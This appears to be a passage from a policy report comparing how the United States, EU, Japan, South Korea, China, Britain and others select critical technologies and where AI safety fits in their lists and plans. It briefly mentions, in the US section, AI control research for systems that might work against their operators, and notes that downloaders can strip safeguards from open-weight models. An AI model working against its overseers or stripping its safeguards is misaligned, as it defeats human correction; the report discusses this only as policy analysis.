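The 2022 update added hypersonics, directed energy, nuclear energy, renewable energy and financial technology to the list, and removed the separate headings for agriculture, medicine and conventional weapons. The official total of 19 areas includes "Networked Sensors and Sensing", which may be a drafting error because it has no subfields and nearly repeats another heading.

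In 2024 officials merged nuclear and renewable energy into "clean energy" and put financial technology under data security. They also moved positioning, navigation and timing from a subfield of space technology to its own heading.

In 2026, officials cut the list from 18 areas to 14 through two mergers and two deletions. They combined materials with manufacturing, and AI with autonomous systems. They deleted gas turbine engines and human-machine interfaces, but kept brain-computer interfaces under computing. They also narrowed clean energy to nuclear energy, which removed batteries and renewable power. Post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers, returned to the list. It had been on the 2022 list and was removed in 2024, although Tom's Hardware counts it among the new subfields.

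Phoenix's *白宫不装了，一张“作战地图”曝光* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, interprets the cuts as removing fields that are already commercial and matter less to security. This fits the removal of data centres, which private companies are building anyway, but fits less well with digital assets such as cryptocurrencies staying on the list. The White House gave no reasons for the cuts.

Some press reports give the wrong number of areas. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) counts 15, but the strategy's appendix lists 14. The main text names 12 of them as important on the battlefield, and the appendix adds biotechnology and quantum technology.

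### AI safety in the subfields

The 2020 list had one entry for AI and another for autonomous systems, with no detail under either. The later lists divide AI as follows.

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building models | Machine learning; deep learning; reinforcement learning; next-generation AI | Machine learning; deep learning; reinforcement learning; foundation models; generative AI; synthetic data | Foundation models; next-generation techniques such as continual learning; distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning |
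| Perceiving and reasoning | Perception and recognition; planning and reasoning | Perception and recognition; planning and reasoning | Perception and sensor fusion; planning and reasoning |
| Robots and autonomy | Under a separate heading | Under a separate heading | Robotics; multi-agent systems and swarms; autonomous systems; autonomous command and control |
| Safety and security | "Safe and/or secure AI" | "AI assurance and assessment techniques"; "Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use" | "Interpretability and control"; "Adversarial robustness and AI security"; "Autonomous agent identification and authentication" |

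The list included AI safety from the first year it had subfields, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. The entry was vague, though, because "safe and/or secure AI" could describe work that only protected models from hackers. The 2024 list was broader and gave assurance its own entry.

The 2026 entries are more specific. "Interpretability and control" is the first entry to mention interpretability, so a laboratory that works on it can now cite its own field on the list. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when given inputs designed to fool it. Agent identification covers ways to tell which AI agent is acting, which will matter more as agents log in to systems and interact with one another.

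The AI entry therefore still lists security, and it now includes two technical lines of safety research. It no longer contains the words "safety", "trust" or "responsible use", but the loss of assurance probably matters more. In 2024, an official who wanted to fund better tests for dangerous capabilities could cite the assurance subfield, which plainly covered them. In 2026, the official would have to argue that such tests belong under control or security. That argument is reasonable, but a colleague with a competing project could dispute it.

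The White House did not define "control", so its meaning is also unclear. In AI safety research, it usually means keeping a system within limits its operators have set, even if the system works against them. In a military document, it could mean steering a drone. The safety meaning is more likely, because officials paired the word with interpretability and listed "autonomous command and control" separately.

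The merger with autonomous systems also means that an agency could spend its whole AI budget on drone swarms and still be working on a listed subfield and giving "AI and autonomy" the dedicated focus that the White House asked for. Some of the listed work may also make safety harder. With continual learning, for example, a model keeps learning after its release, so tests done beforehand may no longer describe the system that people are using.

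### Artificial general intelligence and the promised AI plan

The strategy mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) once, in a passage on technologies that could transform security. The White House wrote that approaching or achieving AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

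AI appears in several places in the White House strategy. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* sorts the contents into four levels of priority. Military AI is at the top, with undersea and space technology, and AGI is in a separate group of possible breakthroughs to watch over the long term. Breaking Defense also notes that the White House wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space but only "competitive advantage" in AI.

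The White House's answer to the threats from AGI is to lead in developing it. It argued that resilience to new technology "cannot mean halting technological progress" and that a leading country is less likely to be surprised by a breakthrough. Leading is a sensible response to the danger that a rival develops AGI first, but it does not address the danger that an American company builds a system it cannot control, and might increase that danger if companies skip tests to stay ahead. Interpretability and control research would help, but the White House did not connect those subfields to its remark about AGI.

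The strategy allows for an alternative to racing. The White House wrote that "cooperative mutual restraint" can sometimes serve American interests, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space. It plans to keep assessing new technologies to find where restraint would be useful. The strategy neither proposes nor rules out restraint for AI.

OSTP and the National Security Council are to coordinate a strategy or plan for each listed technology "at the next level of detail", taking account of how competitors might respond. The White House set no deadline. The AI plan was still to come when The Next Web reported on the strategy in August 2026. It could define "control" and give model testing a clear place again.

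### The dispute over open-weight models

The most prominent criticism of the 2026 list has been that it omits open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify because their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public. Neither these models nor open-source software appears anywhere in the strategy. The journalist Patrick Tucker pointed this out a day after publication, and the summary of his article *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military, deterring China* (2026) refers to "a glaring omission".

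According to The Next Web, Tucker argued that the White House had sided with a few well-connected companies and their energy-hungry approach to AI, at the expense of cheaper alternatives. He drew on an essay by Michael Schiffer of the Center for American Progress, who argued that export controls could no longer decide which country leads in AI. Schiffer wrote that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. His essay supports the view that open-weight models matter, but it predates press reports on the strategy and does not mention it, so it is not evidence of why OSTP left them out.

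There is also a safety argument for listing open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority. He points out that most of the capable ones are Chinese, and cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the best of them were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. If much of the world will use such models anyway, the United States has an interest in making some that are harder to misuse. However, nobody can be sure that users would choose the safer models, and people who want to misuse a capable American model could also download it.

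The list's omission of open-weight models is weak evidence that the White House opposes them. According to the appendix, its subfields "illustrate" each area and "are not meant to be comprehensive", and "foundation models" covers both open and closed models. The list also mostly names kinds of technology, whereas publishing the weights is a way of releasing a model. A year earlier, the same administration had supported open models in its AI Action Plan, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

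In the same month, the White House showed AI companies an unpublished framework for testing the most advanced models before release. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, the White House asks companies to submit only closed American models with the strongest cyber capabilities, and submission is voluntary. American open-weight models are exempt for now. The exemption spares their developers some work, but it also means the government might not test these models before the public can download them, after which nobody can withdraw them.

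### Agreement compared with scoring

Writing the list by agreement among agencies draws on what their officials know. An intelligence agency, for example, can nominate a technology based on secret evidence that would not appear in patent counts. Agencies that helped write a list also have more reason to act on it, although nobody has published evidence that they do.

Choosing technologies by agreement has an advantage for AI safety. Interpretability would probably rank low on indicators such as patents and investment, but a committee can list a small field if one member nominates it and nobody firmly opposes it. That may be how "safe and/or secure AI" got onto the list in 2022, when few companies were selling it.

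Because subfields are easy to add, lists also become long. An agency gains little by opposing another agency's nomination and may need that agency's support for its own. If each of the 18 bodies added six subfields that no other body had named, the list would have 108, close to the 103 of 2022. The next list, agreed by the same bodies, was longer. A list that long does little to help an official choose between two subfields on it.

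One person with authority can cut a list more easily. The Pentagon's own list of critical technologies had grown to 14 areas, including "trusted AI and autonomy". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pares down list of critical emerging technology areas* describes how Emil Michael, the official in charge of research, reduced it to six in November 2025. According to MeriTalk, his reason was that so many categories slowed the delivery of new systems. This approach is quick and makes it clear who is responsible, but the list then depends on the view of one official, who can drop safety as easily as any other area.

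When agencies agree a list, secrecy is a more serious weakness than length, but it is avoidable. The National Science Foundation has a separate list of key technologies, which Congress wrote into law and the foundation must review every year. Its *Request for Information on Key Technology Focus Areas* (2025) invited universities, companies, local governments and anyone else to suggest changes. The U.S. Code specifies what the review must consider, including whether federal investment has created jobs and how the United States compares with China. Outsiders can therefore see these criteria and send in evidence, even if they cannot see how officials weigh it.

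Agreement also depends on how well OSTP coordinates other agencies, and auditors see room for improvement. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted ten recommendations that OSTP had not yet carried out. It gave four of them priority because they could significantly improve coordination on science and technology.

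Britain's scores for 2023 are as secret as the American nominations, so scoring is not automatically more open. A ministry that prefers agreement to scoring can still make its list easier to check. It could publish how many bodies nominated each subfield, withholding the names where security requires it, have a senior official rank the results, and give a one-line reason for every deletion. In 2026, such a reason would have shown whether OSTP had stopped regarding AI assurance as critical or had only moved it under another heading.

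## How the European Union, Japan, South Korea, China and others choose

Few governments have explained how they chose their critical technologies as fully as Britain did in 2021. Most publish a few criteria and a finished list but say little about how they applied the criteria. The widest comparison is a 2025 study by Japan's Cabinet Office, which covered the lists of seven countries and the European Union while Japan was preparing its own. South Korea and the United States have since replaced their lists.

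### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has promoted "key enabling technologies" since 2009 to make European industry more competitive. By 2023 it was more worried about sensitive technology leaking abroad, and in October it published a new list of ten areas. The European Commission (2023) explained that it had applied three criteria:

- whether a technology could greatly improve performance or transform whole sectors
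- whether it matters to both civilian and military users, and whether some uses could undermine peace and security
- whether people could misuse it to violate human rights

The European Commission's recommendation called these criteria "narrowly defined", but most advanced technologies have both civilian and military users. The ten areas range from AI to advanced materials, manufacturing and recycling. Recycling poses no obvious threat to human rights, so the Commission presumably did not require every technology to meet all three criteria. It chose the areas through an internal analysis and did not publish any scores.

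The Commission considered four areas the most sensitive: semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology. It asked member states to jointly assess the risks in these areas by the end of 2023, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. The annex, the Commission's *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023), gives examples for each area. The AI examples include high-performance computing, cloud computing, data analytics and object recognition, but not safety research.

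An EU recommendation has no binding force, so the list matters mainly through the measures that followed it:

- In January 2024 the EU added five initiatives on trade and research, which covered foreign investment screening, export controls and European investment abroad, according to the Council of the EU's *European economic security*.
- In January 2025 the Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies.
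- Six more technologies were to join the four already under review, as reported in MLex's *Six critical technologies under EU scrutiny for economic security risks*. That would bring the total to ten, the number of areas on the list.

In December 2025 the Commission published a new economic security strategy, with China as its main concern (Corlin, 2025, *EU Commission sharpens its economic doctrine to counter foreign threats*). The Commission wanted to act before problems arose. It planned guidance to keep high-risk foreign suppliers away from EU and national funding, according to *Latest developments in EU economic security policy* (2025), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. It was also looking for ways to protect start-ups in critical technology areas. Member states still controlled the screening of foreign takeovers, although a proposal to give the Commission a stronger role was pending.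 The list of ten areas remains in use, and the European Parliament (2026) still cites it.

Unusually, two of the EU's three criteria concern harm. The list is meant for assessing risk, not for promotion, so a more dangerous technology belongs higher on it. But the criteria cover only harm that people do with a technology. If a European laboratory lost control of its own AI model, the resulting harm would fall outside all three criteria, and the usual responses to leakage, such as export controls, would not prevent it.

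### Japan

Japan has two sets of critical technologies. The first comes from the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which covers advanced technologies that could become important to daily life and the economy. To count as a "specified critical technology", one of these must also be able to endanger the country in at least one of three ways:

1. Outsiders could misuse the technology.
2. Outsiders could misuse information from its development.
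3. Japan could come to depend on foreign goods or services that use the technology, and then lose access to them.

Japanese government guidelines from September 2022 list 20 broad areas for officials to consider, including AI and machine learning. The government funds research into such technologies through the K Program, whose projects usually last about five years and aim at practical use within about ten.

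The second set is in the Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopts every five years. The plans of 2001 and 2006 set four priority fields, including life sciences and information technology. Later plans focused on social goals or left the choice of fields to separate strategies. The seventh plan, which the cabinet approved in March 2026 for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, names technologies again. The Nation (2026) reported that it was meant to promote domestic development of AI and semiconductors and to stop them leaking overseas.

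In the plan, Japan's Cabinet Office lists 17 "emerging and foundational" areas, from shipbuilding to space. Six of them are also "national strategic technology areas" and receive more support:

- AI and advanced robots
- quantum technologies
- semiconductors and communications
- biotechnology and health care
- fusion energy
- space

#### How Japan chose the six

A working group of the government's science and technology council proposed the six in November 2025. Each had to pass three tests: future value to the economy and society, novelty and promise, and Japan's existing or potential strength. The working group described its evidence for each test.

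For future value, it used market forecasts for the 2030s and a study in which NEDO, a public research and development agency, started from social problems and worked back to technologies. For novelty, it used a national Delphi survey of experts and innovation scores from a public science think tank. For strength, it used counts of papers and patents, along with the Critical Technology Tracker from ASPI, the Australian think tank. It also used the industry ministry's analysis for both novelty and strength.

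This is more evidence than most governments describe, but the working group did not say what score a technology needed to pass each test or which candidates had failed. Its market evidence would not have been enough to choose the six, because it named ten fields with high growth potential, including aviation, marine technology and mobility, none of which was chosen.

The market figures published by Japan's Cabinet Office are also unreliable. One forecast puts the quantum computing market at 0.1 trillion yen in 2030, and another puts it at 1.8 trillion yen in 2032. A third puts the fusion market at 70 trillion yen by 2030, although fusion reactors are still experimental. The largest figure, 1,382 trillion yen for "next-generation cars", comes from a forecast whose title refers to all passenger cars. The Cabinet Office warned readers not to compare the figures directly because they come from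 different sources.

The working group had proposed 16 emerging areas. By March 2026 the cabinet had added a 17th, defence technology, but the plan includes no reason for the addition. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's growth strategy also has 17 sectors, with 61 technologies and products selected for support, according to Digital Watch's *Japan expands strategic investment in AI, quantum computing, and drones*. The matching numbers suggest that officials wanted the two lists to align, although the plan does not confirm this.

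#### What listing brings, and where safety appears

All 17 areas have priority in several research programmes. For the six strategic areas, the government is creating a separate research tax credit, which companies can carry forward for three years. The rate is higher for joint research with certified university centres. The government has promised to support the six for all five years so that companies and universities can plan, though it will review developments in case circumstances change sharply. It can revise the longer list more freely. A new institute for critical technology strategy, due to start work in fiscal 2026, will advise on these reviews.

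The AI entry covers software for running machine-learning computers, machine-learning algorithms, supporting programs and the core technologies of AI robots, but has no safety subfield. Research on making AI models transparent and reliable appears in an earlier chapter, on AI in science. The government therefore intends to support some safety research, but a company working on interpretability may have to argue that its work fits one of the software headings to claim the new tax credit.

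The working group also cited a forecast that AI able to outperform experts at every intellectual task could come into use in the 2030s. It counted the forecast as evidence that AI was promising and did not discuss how to control such a system.

### South Korea

South Korea has revised its list often and backed it with a law. Kim reported in *South Korea Also Moves to Secure Technological Sovereignty* that the government named ten essential technologies in December 2021 and aimed to reach 90% of the leading countries' level by 2030. In 2022 it expanded the list to 12 "national strategic technologies" with 50 subfields. The special act on these technologies, in force since September 2023, requires a five-year master plan and yearly plans for each field, according to the IEA's *Special Act on National Strategic Technology Development* (2024).

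To draw up the 2022 list, officials collected views from companies, universities and research institutes. They also studied supply chain weaknesses, the likely effects on trade, diplomacy and security, and the chances of creating new industries. A committee under the president's science and technology advisory council played the central role.

The government gave three criteria, but each technology appears under only one of them:

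- **Innovation leadership:** semiconductors and displays, batteries, mobility, and nuclear power
- **Future challenge:** biotechnology, space and marine technology, hydrogen, and cyber security
- **Essential foundation:** AI, communications, robots, and quantum technologies

In Japan, a technology had to pass all three tests to become one of the six. The Korean criteria work more like categories for technologies that officials had already chosen. This lets the government favour an established industry and an unproven one for different reasons, but it makes rejecting a technology harder, since almost anything promising fits at least one category.

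#### The 2026 revision

In May 2025 the science ministry planned to update the list by September, according to Financial News (2025). The advisory council did not approve the changes until 27 April 2026, and ministers launched the new system in June. It covers 55 technologies in ten areas, grouped under three missions: leading the shift to AI, leading in trade and security, and laying foundations for future innovation.

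The list has fewer areas but more technologies. Officials combined robots with mobility, and security with networks, and created a new area for materials because of concern about supply chains and the use of AI in research. Additions include brain-computer interfaces, reusable rockets, drones and semiconductors for defence, according to Digital Today's *Nanotechnology master plan to upgrade national strategic technology framework*.

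South Korea's government will spend 8.6 trillion won (about $5.8 billion) on research into strategic technologies in 2026, 30% more than in 2025, according to Digital Today's *Government steps up push to foster NEXT national strategic technologies* (2026). It plans to invest 60 trillion won over five years. Digital Today's *NEXT project to secure world-leading tech by 2030 and world-first by 2040* reports that programmes formally designated under the act will get priority in the research budget, and that companies taking part will have to contribute a smaller share of the cost.

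Operating in a listed field does not guarantee that a company's own technology counts. The company can apply for confirmation, and experts then review the specific technology. Digital Today (2026) reported that they reviewed 38 technologies in the first round of 2026 and confirmed three. This test is much stricter than the one for adding a whole field to the list.

#### Four laws and 513 technologies

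The strategic technologies are only one of several Korean lists. Before the 2026 revision, four laws covered 513 entries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Management of 513 Strategic Technologies*:

- 50 national strategic technologies, for research support
- 365 technologies that qualify for tax incentives
- 19 advanced strategic technologies, for industrial support
- 79 national core technologies, for protection

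The law firm Shin & Kim explains that South Korea restricts the export and transfer of national core technologies. A semiconductor company could therefore qualify for a tax break under one law and need permission to sell its technology abroad under another.

In March 2026 ministers agreed to sort the 513 entries into 19 common fields while leaving each law's procedures in place. Technologies that appear under all four laws will get priority for support. The common fields make the system easier to follow, but the priority rule means that a technology that matters greatly for one purpose will lose out to one that qualifies under all four laws. The government also promised regular reviews to add and remove technologies.

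South Korea included safety earlier than most, with "safe and trustworthy AI" as one of the four AI subfields on its 2022 list. In 2024 PACST, the president's advisory council, published research priorities that included explainable AI, removing bias, AI security and detecting deepfakes. These would help with misuse and some malfunctions, but they barely address loss of control. Digital Today's reports on the 2026 list mention better AI infrastructure among the changes, but not safety.

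### China

China names its critical technologies in five-year plans, which cover the whole economy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning ministry, reviews the current plan's progress and drafts the next one. The Communist Party turns the results into a formal proposal, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopts the plan. Japan's Cabinet Office notes that China has not published details of how officials choose the technologies.

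China's 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, had seven frontier areas: AI, quantum information, integrated circuits, brain science, genetics and biotechnology, clinical medicine, and exploration of space, the deep earth, the deep sea and the poles. The stated criteria were that a technology should be at the international frontier, matter strategically to the economy, meet a great national need or affect people's lives and health. These criteria are broad enough to justify choosing almost any major research field.

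The party approved its proposal for the 15th plan in October 2025. The proposal called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. It also named future industries to develop, including quantum technology, fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots with AI.

The proposal presents AI as a danger as well as an opportunity. According to Japan's working group, the party wants stronger national security capabilities in emerging fields such as AI, data, biology, space and drones. It also calls for better laws, standards and ethical rules for AI. It is hard to judge how much of this concerns AI safety, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Officials could use the word for preventing a model from malfunctioning, protecting it from hackers or controlling its political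 output.

After China's legislature adopts a five-year plan, ministries write more detailed plans for their own sectors. In December 2021, for example, the industry ministry and other departments issued one for robotics. Provinces also write five-year plans, which have to fit the national one. A technology on the national list can therefore end up with dozens of local programmes even if no central body funds them all.

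This system spreads priorities quickly, but it also encourages provinces to copy one another. Provincial officials depend on Beijing for approval and promotion, so they have good reason to choose the fields Beijing has named, even if their province has few researchers or companies in them. In July 2025 the party newspaper *People's Daily* reported that Xi Jinping had questioned whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

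### Australia, the Netherlands, Germany and India

**Australia** published its first List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest in 2021. The industry department revised it in May 2023 after a public consultation. The current list has seven areas and 37 examples. Its three criteria are economic prosperity, national security and social cohesion. The list exists mainly to coordinate government work and creates no obligations by itself.

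Australia's defence science agency commissioned the research organisation RAND to design a method for ranking the technologies. It had to balance the three criteria and allow for the country's limited capacity, in both the short and the long term. Social cohesion, an unusual criterion, could apply to AI that spreads false information or deepens divisions. But like the EU's human rights criterion, it does not show whether engineers can keep a system under control.

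In its National Technology Strategy of January 2024, **the Netherlands** narrowed a list of 44 key technologies to ten, considering the economy, social problems and national security. The ten include AI and data science, quantum technologies and semiconductors. Dutch companies are strong in three others, optical systems, imaging and mechatronics (combined mechanical and electronic engineering). The most famous of these companies is ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Both lists are public, so readers can at least see which 34 technologies the government left out.

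**Germany** chose its technologies in coalition talks. After the election of February 2025, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats set up 16 working groups, one of which covered education, research and innovation. That group produced a list of six key technologies: AI, quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. Japan's Cabinet Office could not find out what criteria the group used. The German cabinet kept the same six in its High-Tech Agenda of July 2025.

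The coalition agreement also named five strategic research fields, one of which was the humanities and social sciences. It promised a research system open to all technologies, while giving six of them priority. A list negotiated this way has strong political support because both parties signed it, but it may reflect what each party wanted more than any comparison of technologies.

**India** has chosen technologies largely through funding programmes. In July 2025 the cabinet approved a Research, Development and Innovation scheme of 1 trillion rupees, about $12 billion, which offers companies cheap long-term finance. Its fields include AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, energy and space, and a group of senior officials can change them. The scheme also covers technologies that India needs for strategic reasons, so the government can respond quickly without drawing up a new list, but companies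 are less certain about what will count.

### What the lists have in common

The table compares the current lists with those of Britain and the United States. For China it uses the 14th plan's criteria and areas.

| Government | Who decides | Main criteria | Size | Effect | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (2023) | European Commission | Transformative power, military use, human rights | 10 areas | Not binding, but guides risk reviews | Misuse is a criterion |
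| Japan (2026) | Cabinet, advised by a working group | Future value, novelty, national strength | 17 areas, 6 of them strategic | Research funding; tax credits for the 6 | Reliability research, outside the list |
| South Korea (2026) | Ministries and the president's advisory council | Economy, security, future industries | 10 areas, 55 technologies | Priority in the research budget, under a special act | A subfield in 2022 |
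| China (2021) | Communist Party, planners and legislature | Scientific frontier, economy, national need, health | 7 areas | Guides ministries and provinces | Part of security aims in the 2025 proposal |
| Australia (2023) | Industry department | Prosperity, security, social cohesion | 7 areas, 37 examples | Coordinates government work | No separate area |
| Netherlands (2024) | Government | Economy, social problems, security | 10 technologies | Guides policy and funding | No separate entry |
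| Germany (2025) | Coalition parties, then cabinet | Not published | 6 technologies | Priority for federal support | No separate entry |
| India (2025) | Cabinet and senior officials | Growth and strategic need | Several broad fields | Access to finance | In a separate AI programme |
| Britain (2023) | Ministers, advised by officials | Eight criteria, weights unpublished | 5 technologies | Guides policy and funding | None |
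| United States (2026) | White House | Critical importance to national security | 14 areas, 87 subfields | Focus for research; guides controls | Subfields for interpretability, control and security |

AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology appear in every row, though under different names. The comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office found in 2025 that all eight governments it studied listed those three, and six listed semiconductors. The lists differed more on energy, farming, transport and the sea.

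Some of this agreement comes from the way people compare lists. The Cabinet Office's summary lists AI and quantum technologies for France, but neither is among the ten goals of France 2030, the investment plan on which the summary is based. Those goals include small nuclear reactors, low-carbon aircraft and healthier food. France started by asking how to produce better, live better and understand the world better, and ended up with a list of things to build. Broad labels also hide differences, since "AI" includes robots on the Japanese list and cloud computing on the EU's.

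Governments also look at much of the same evidence. They can all read the same research papers, patent counts and market forecasts, and Japan used an Australian tracker to judge its own strengths. AI would do well on almost any set of indicators, so ten governments could choose it independently. But shared evidence can also spread errors. If a market forecast is too high, every ministry that relies on it will overestimate the technology.

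Governments also seem to imitate one another. Japan's 2022 guidelines have 20 areas, as the American list did in 2020, and both include medical and public health technology and protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These headings are unusual enough to suggest that Japanese officials borrowed from the American list, though they may have chosen them independently. When Japan's working group proposed its six strategic areas in 2025, it added that other countries tended to choose the same fields.

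Following other countries can be sensible. In June 2026 South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that the United States was restricting exports of Anthropic's latest AI model. He concluded that "our own technological capabilities are more important than ever", according to Bloomingbit. A country that could lose access to foreign AI has a reason to develop its own, even without a particular advantage in the field. But the need to secure access is little indication of whether the country could sell its own AI abroad or lead the world in it.

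Choices based on national evidence should differ from country to country, because countries have different strengths. The Dutch listing of optical systems and the South Korean listing of batteries fit this pattern. Quantum technology is harder to explain this way, because all of these governments list it even though some have far better quantum research than others. A shared fear that quantum computers will break today's encryption may explain its presence on every list better than market prospects do. None of these governments has published enough to show how much each reason counted.

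A ministry can check whether its list imitates others by recording the evidence for each technology before officials look at other countries' lists. If a technology qualifies only after they have seen those lists, the ministry can still include it, but should give rivalry or the risk of losing access as the reason.

Safety research has not spread across governments' lists of critical technologies the way AI has. The United States added "interpretability and control" to its list only in August 2026, so other governments have had little time to copy it. South Korea listed its safety subfield earlier, but neither the EU's 2023 examples of AI nor Japan's 2026 AI entry included anything like it.

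## Writing down what the government wants from AI

A critical technology list shows that a government cares about AI, but not what it wants AI to do. Officials need a stated aim to choose between projects, and outsiders need one to judge the results. A usable aim has four parts:

- **Result.** What will be different if the policy works.
- **Responsible body.** The organisation that must answer for the result and has the means to bring it about.
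- **Date.** When the result is due.
- **Measure.** The evidence that will show whether it happened.

British ministers have written aims like this for other technologies. The UK government's *Science & Technology Framework* (2024), a progress update published in February, gives a target of gigabit broadband for 85% of premises by the end of 2025 and puts coverage at 80%. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the lead department. Less tangible aims, such as changing public attitudes, can also have numerical targets. In 2023 DSIT noted that only 57% of people polled thought science could generate more work opportunities, and said this should rise to at least 80% by 2030.

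AI safety is harder to measure than the number of broadband connections, and a bad measure can be worse than none. For example, if a ministry measures safety by the number of tests, officials have a reason to run many easy ones. The ministry can still say which harms it wants to prevent and what evidence would show progress.

### Britain's vision of February 2024

The 2024 update set out a separate vision for each of the five critical technologies. In the one for AI, ministers first declared that the government "is a global AI leader". They then promised to be at the forefront of "understanding and stimulating technological development", to be a "thought leader and convenor on safety", to foster talent and to drive adoption, including in the public sector.

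| Part of the vision | Result | Responsible body | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and stimulating AI | Being at the "forefront", undefined | DSIT | None | None |
| Leading and convening on safety | Influence, with no stated purpose | DSIT | None | None |
| Talent and skills | Enough skilled people to support the other aims | DSIT | None | None |
| Adoption | Better policymaking and productivity growth | DSIT | None | None |

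DSIT appears in every row because it led the whole chapter on critical technologies. The lists of past and planned work below the vision are more specific but mostly describe activities and spending.

Understanding AI and stimulating it are separate aims, and a government can achieve one without the other. If companies build more powerful systems faster than researchers can study them, Britain will have stimulated the technology but will understand less of it. The update contained the beginnings of a separate aim for understanding AI. A new Central AI Risk Function was bringing departments together to assess AI risks, and ministers planned to consult on a risk register within 12 months. They could have set a deadline for finishing the register and made a named department responsible for each risk.

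The government had done the most work on **leading on safety**. Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In the update, the government also promised to work on the next two summits, in South Korea and France. Influence is a reasonable aim for a country that hosts only some of the leading AI companies, since it cannot make foreign systems safe by itself. But the vision does not specify what Britain should use its influence to achieve, so ministers could have met the aim by hosting excellent summits every year, even if AI systems became more dangerous.

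For AI **talent**, the UK government listed £117 million for 12 doctoral training centres and £8.1 million for scholarships, but did not say how many AI researchers the country needed or how many should work on safety. By contrast, the quantum chapter of the same document includes a plan to fund 1,000 PhD studentships over ten years.

Adoption is the only part with a stated purpose, which was better policymaking and higher productivity. Productivity is measurable, but so many other things affect it that a national figure would be a poor measure of AI's effect. A ministry would do better to pick a task, record how long it takes now, and set a date for improving it.

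A usable version of the safety aim might read (with invented details): "By December 2025, the AI Safety Institute will test every leading AI model before its release in Britain for its ability to help people make biological weapons. DSIT will publish the share of serious weaknesses that developers fixed before release." The government could miss this aim because companies might refuse access, but that is an advantage, since ministers would then know that voluntary testing was not enough.

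### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In its March 2023 framework, DSIT defined AI but set out no vision for it or the other four technologies. It promised a white paper on regulation and said twice that the public sector should benefit from large language models "while managing the risks", but it didn't name the risks or say who would manage them. It did, however, name a lead department for each of the framework's ten levers and list outcomes for 2030 under most of them.

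By February 2024, ministers were writing about safety in much more detail. They had founded the AI Safety Institute and wanted to prepare for "rapid and unexpected advances in AI". They also made a case for future binding requirements on the developers of highly capable general-purpose models. They promised to publish more about this by the end of the year, but Labour won the general election in July.

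The UK government's April 2025 framework lists AI as one of the five critical technologies but gives no vision or safety aim for it, and it does not mention the institute. It comes closest to AI safety in a passage on the new Regulatory Innovation Office, which is meant to help businesses bring products to market "quickly and safely" in four fields, including AI.

The cuts to AI were part of a wider shrinking of the framework. Quantum technologies and semiconductors also lost their visions. *What has changed in the new Science and Technology Framework?* (Derby, 2025), written for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, found no lead departments, no particular timeframe and fewer specific commitments. Derby links this to comments by the science minister, Patrick Vallance, who saw the framework as a tool for guiding other strategies rather than a strategy itself. The framework is therefore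 weak evidence of whether Labour cared less about AI safety, and a fair assessment also has to consider the separate AI plan that ministers had published three months earlier.

### Safety in the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Ministers commissioned Matt Clifford to write the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which contains 50 recommendations. His three goals were to build the foundations for AI, spread its use across the economy, and have British companies at the frontier. The plan covers safety under the first of these, in a chapter on regulation, safety and assurance.

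Clifford wanted the government to keep expanding the AI Safety Institute and its research on testing models, basic safety and the resilience of society. He also called on the government to invest significantly in AI assurance and clarify quickly how it would regulate the most advanced models. But he praised Britain's light regulation as a strength and warned against "blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential".

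The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published the same day as the plan, is a better model for a ministry than any of the three frameworks. Its table lists an answer, a delivery date and usually a responsible department for each recommendation. Ministers agreed with Clifford on the institute and went further. DSIT would confirm the institute's funding, consult on legislation covering "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models, and make the institute a statutory body. The delivery date was spring 2025.

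These commitments meet most of the four requirements. DSIT was responsible, the date was clear, and anyone can check whether a law exists. But the results were government actions rather than changes in how safe AI systems are. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report says ministers gave the institute more money, but its passage on the institute mentions neither the consultation nor the statute. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the government had met 38 of the 50 recommendations after a year, but only half of those on regulation.

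The government kept safety research but downgraded safety as an aim in its own right. In 2024, leadership on safety was one of the few things ministers said they wanted from AI policy. In the 2025 plan, safety is mainly a condition for growth and adoption. The government has also been slower to deliver on its promise of binding rules than on its promise of research.

### America's AI Action Plan

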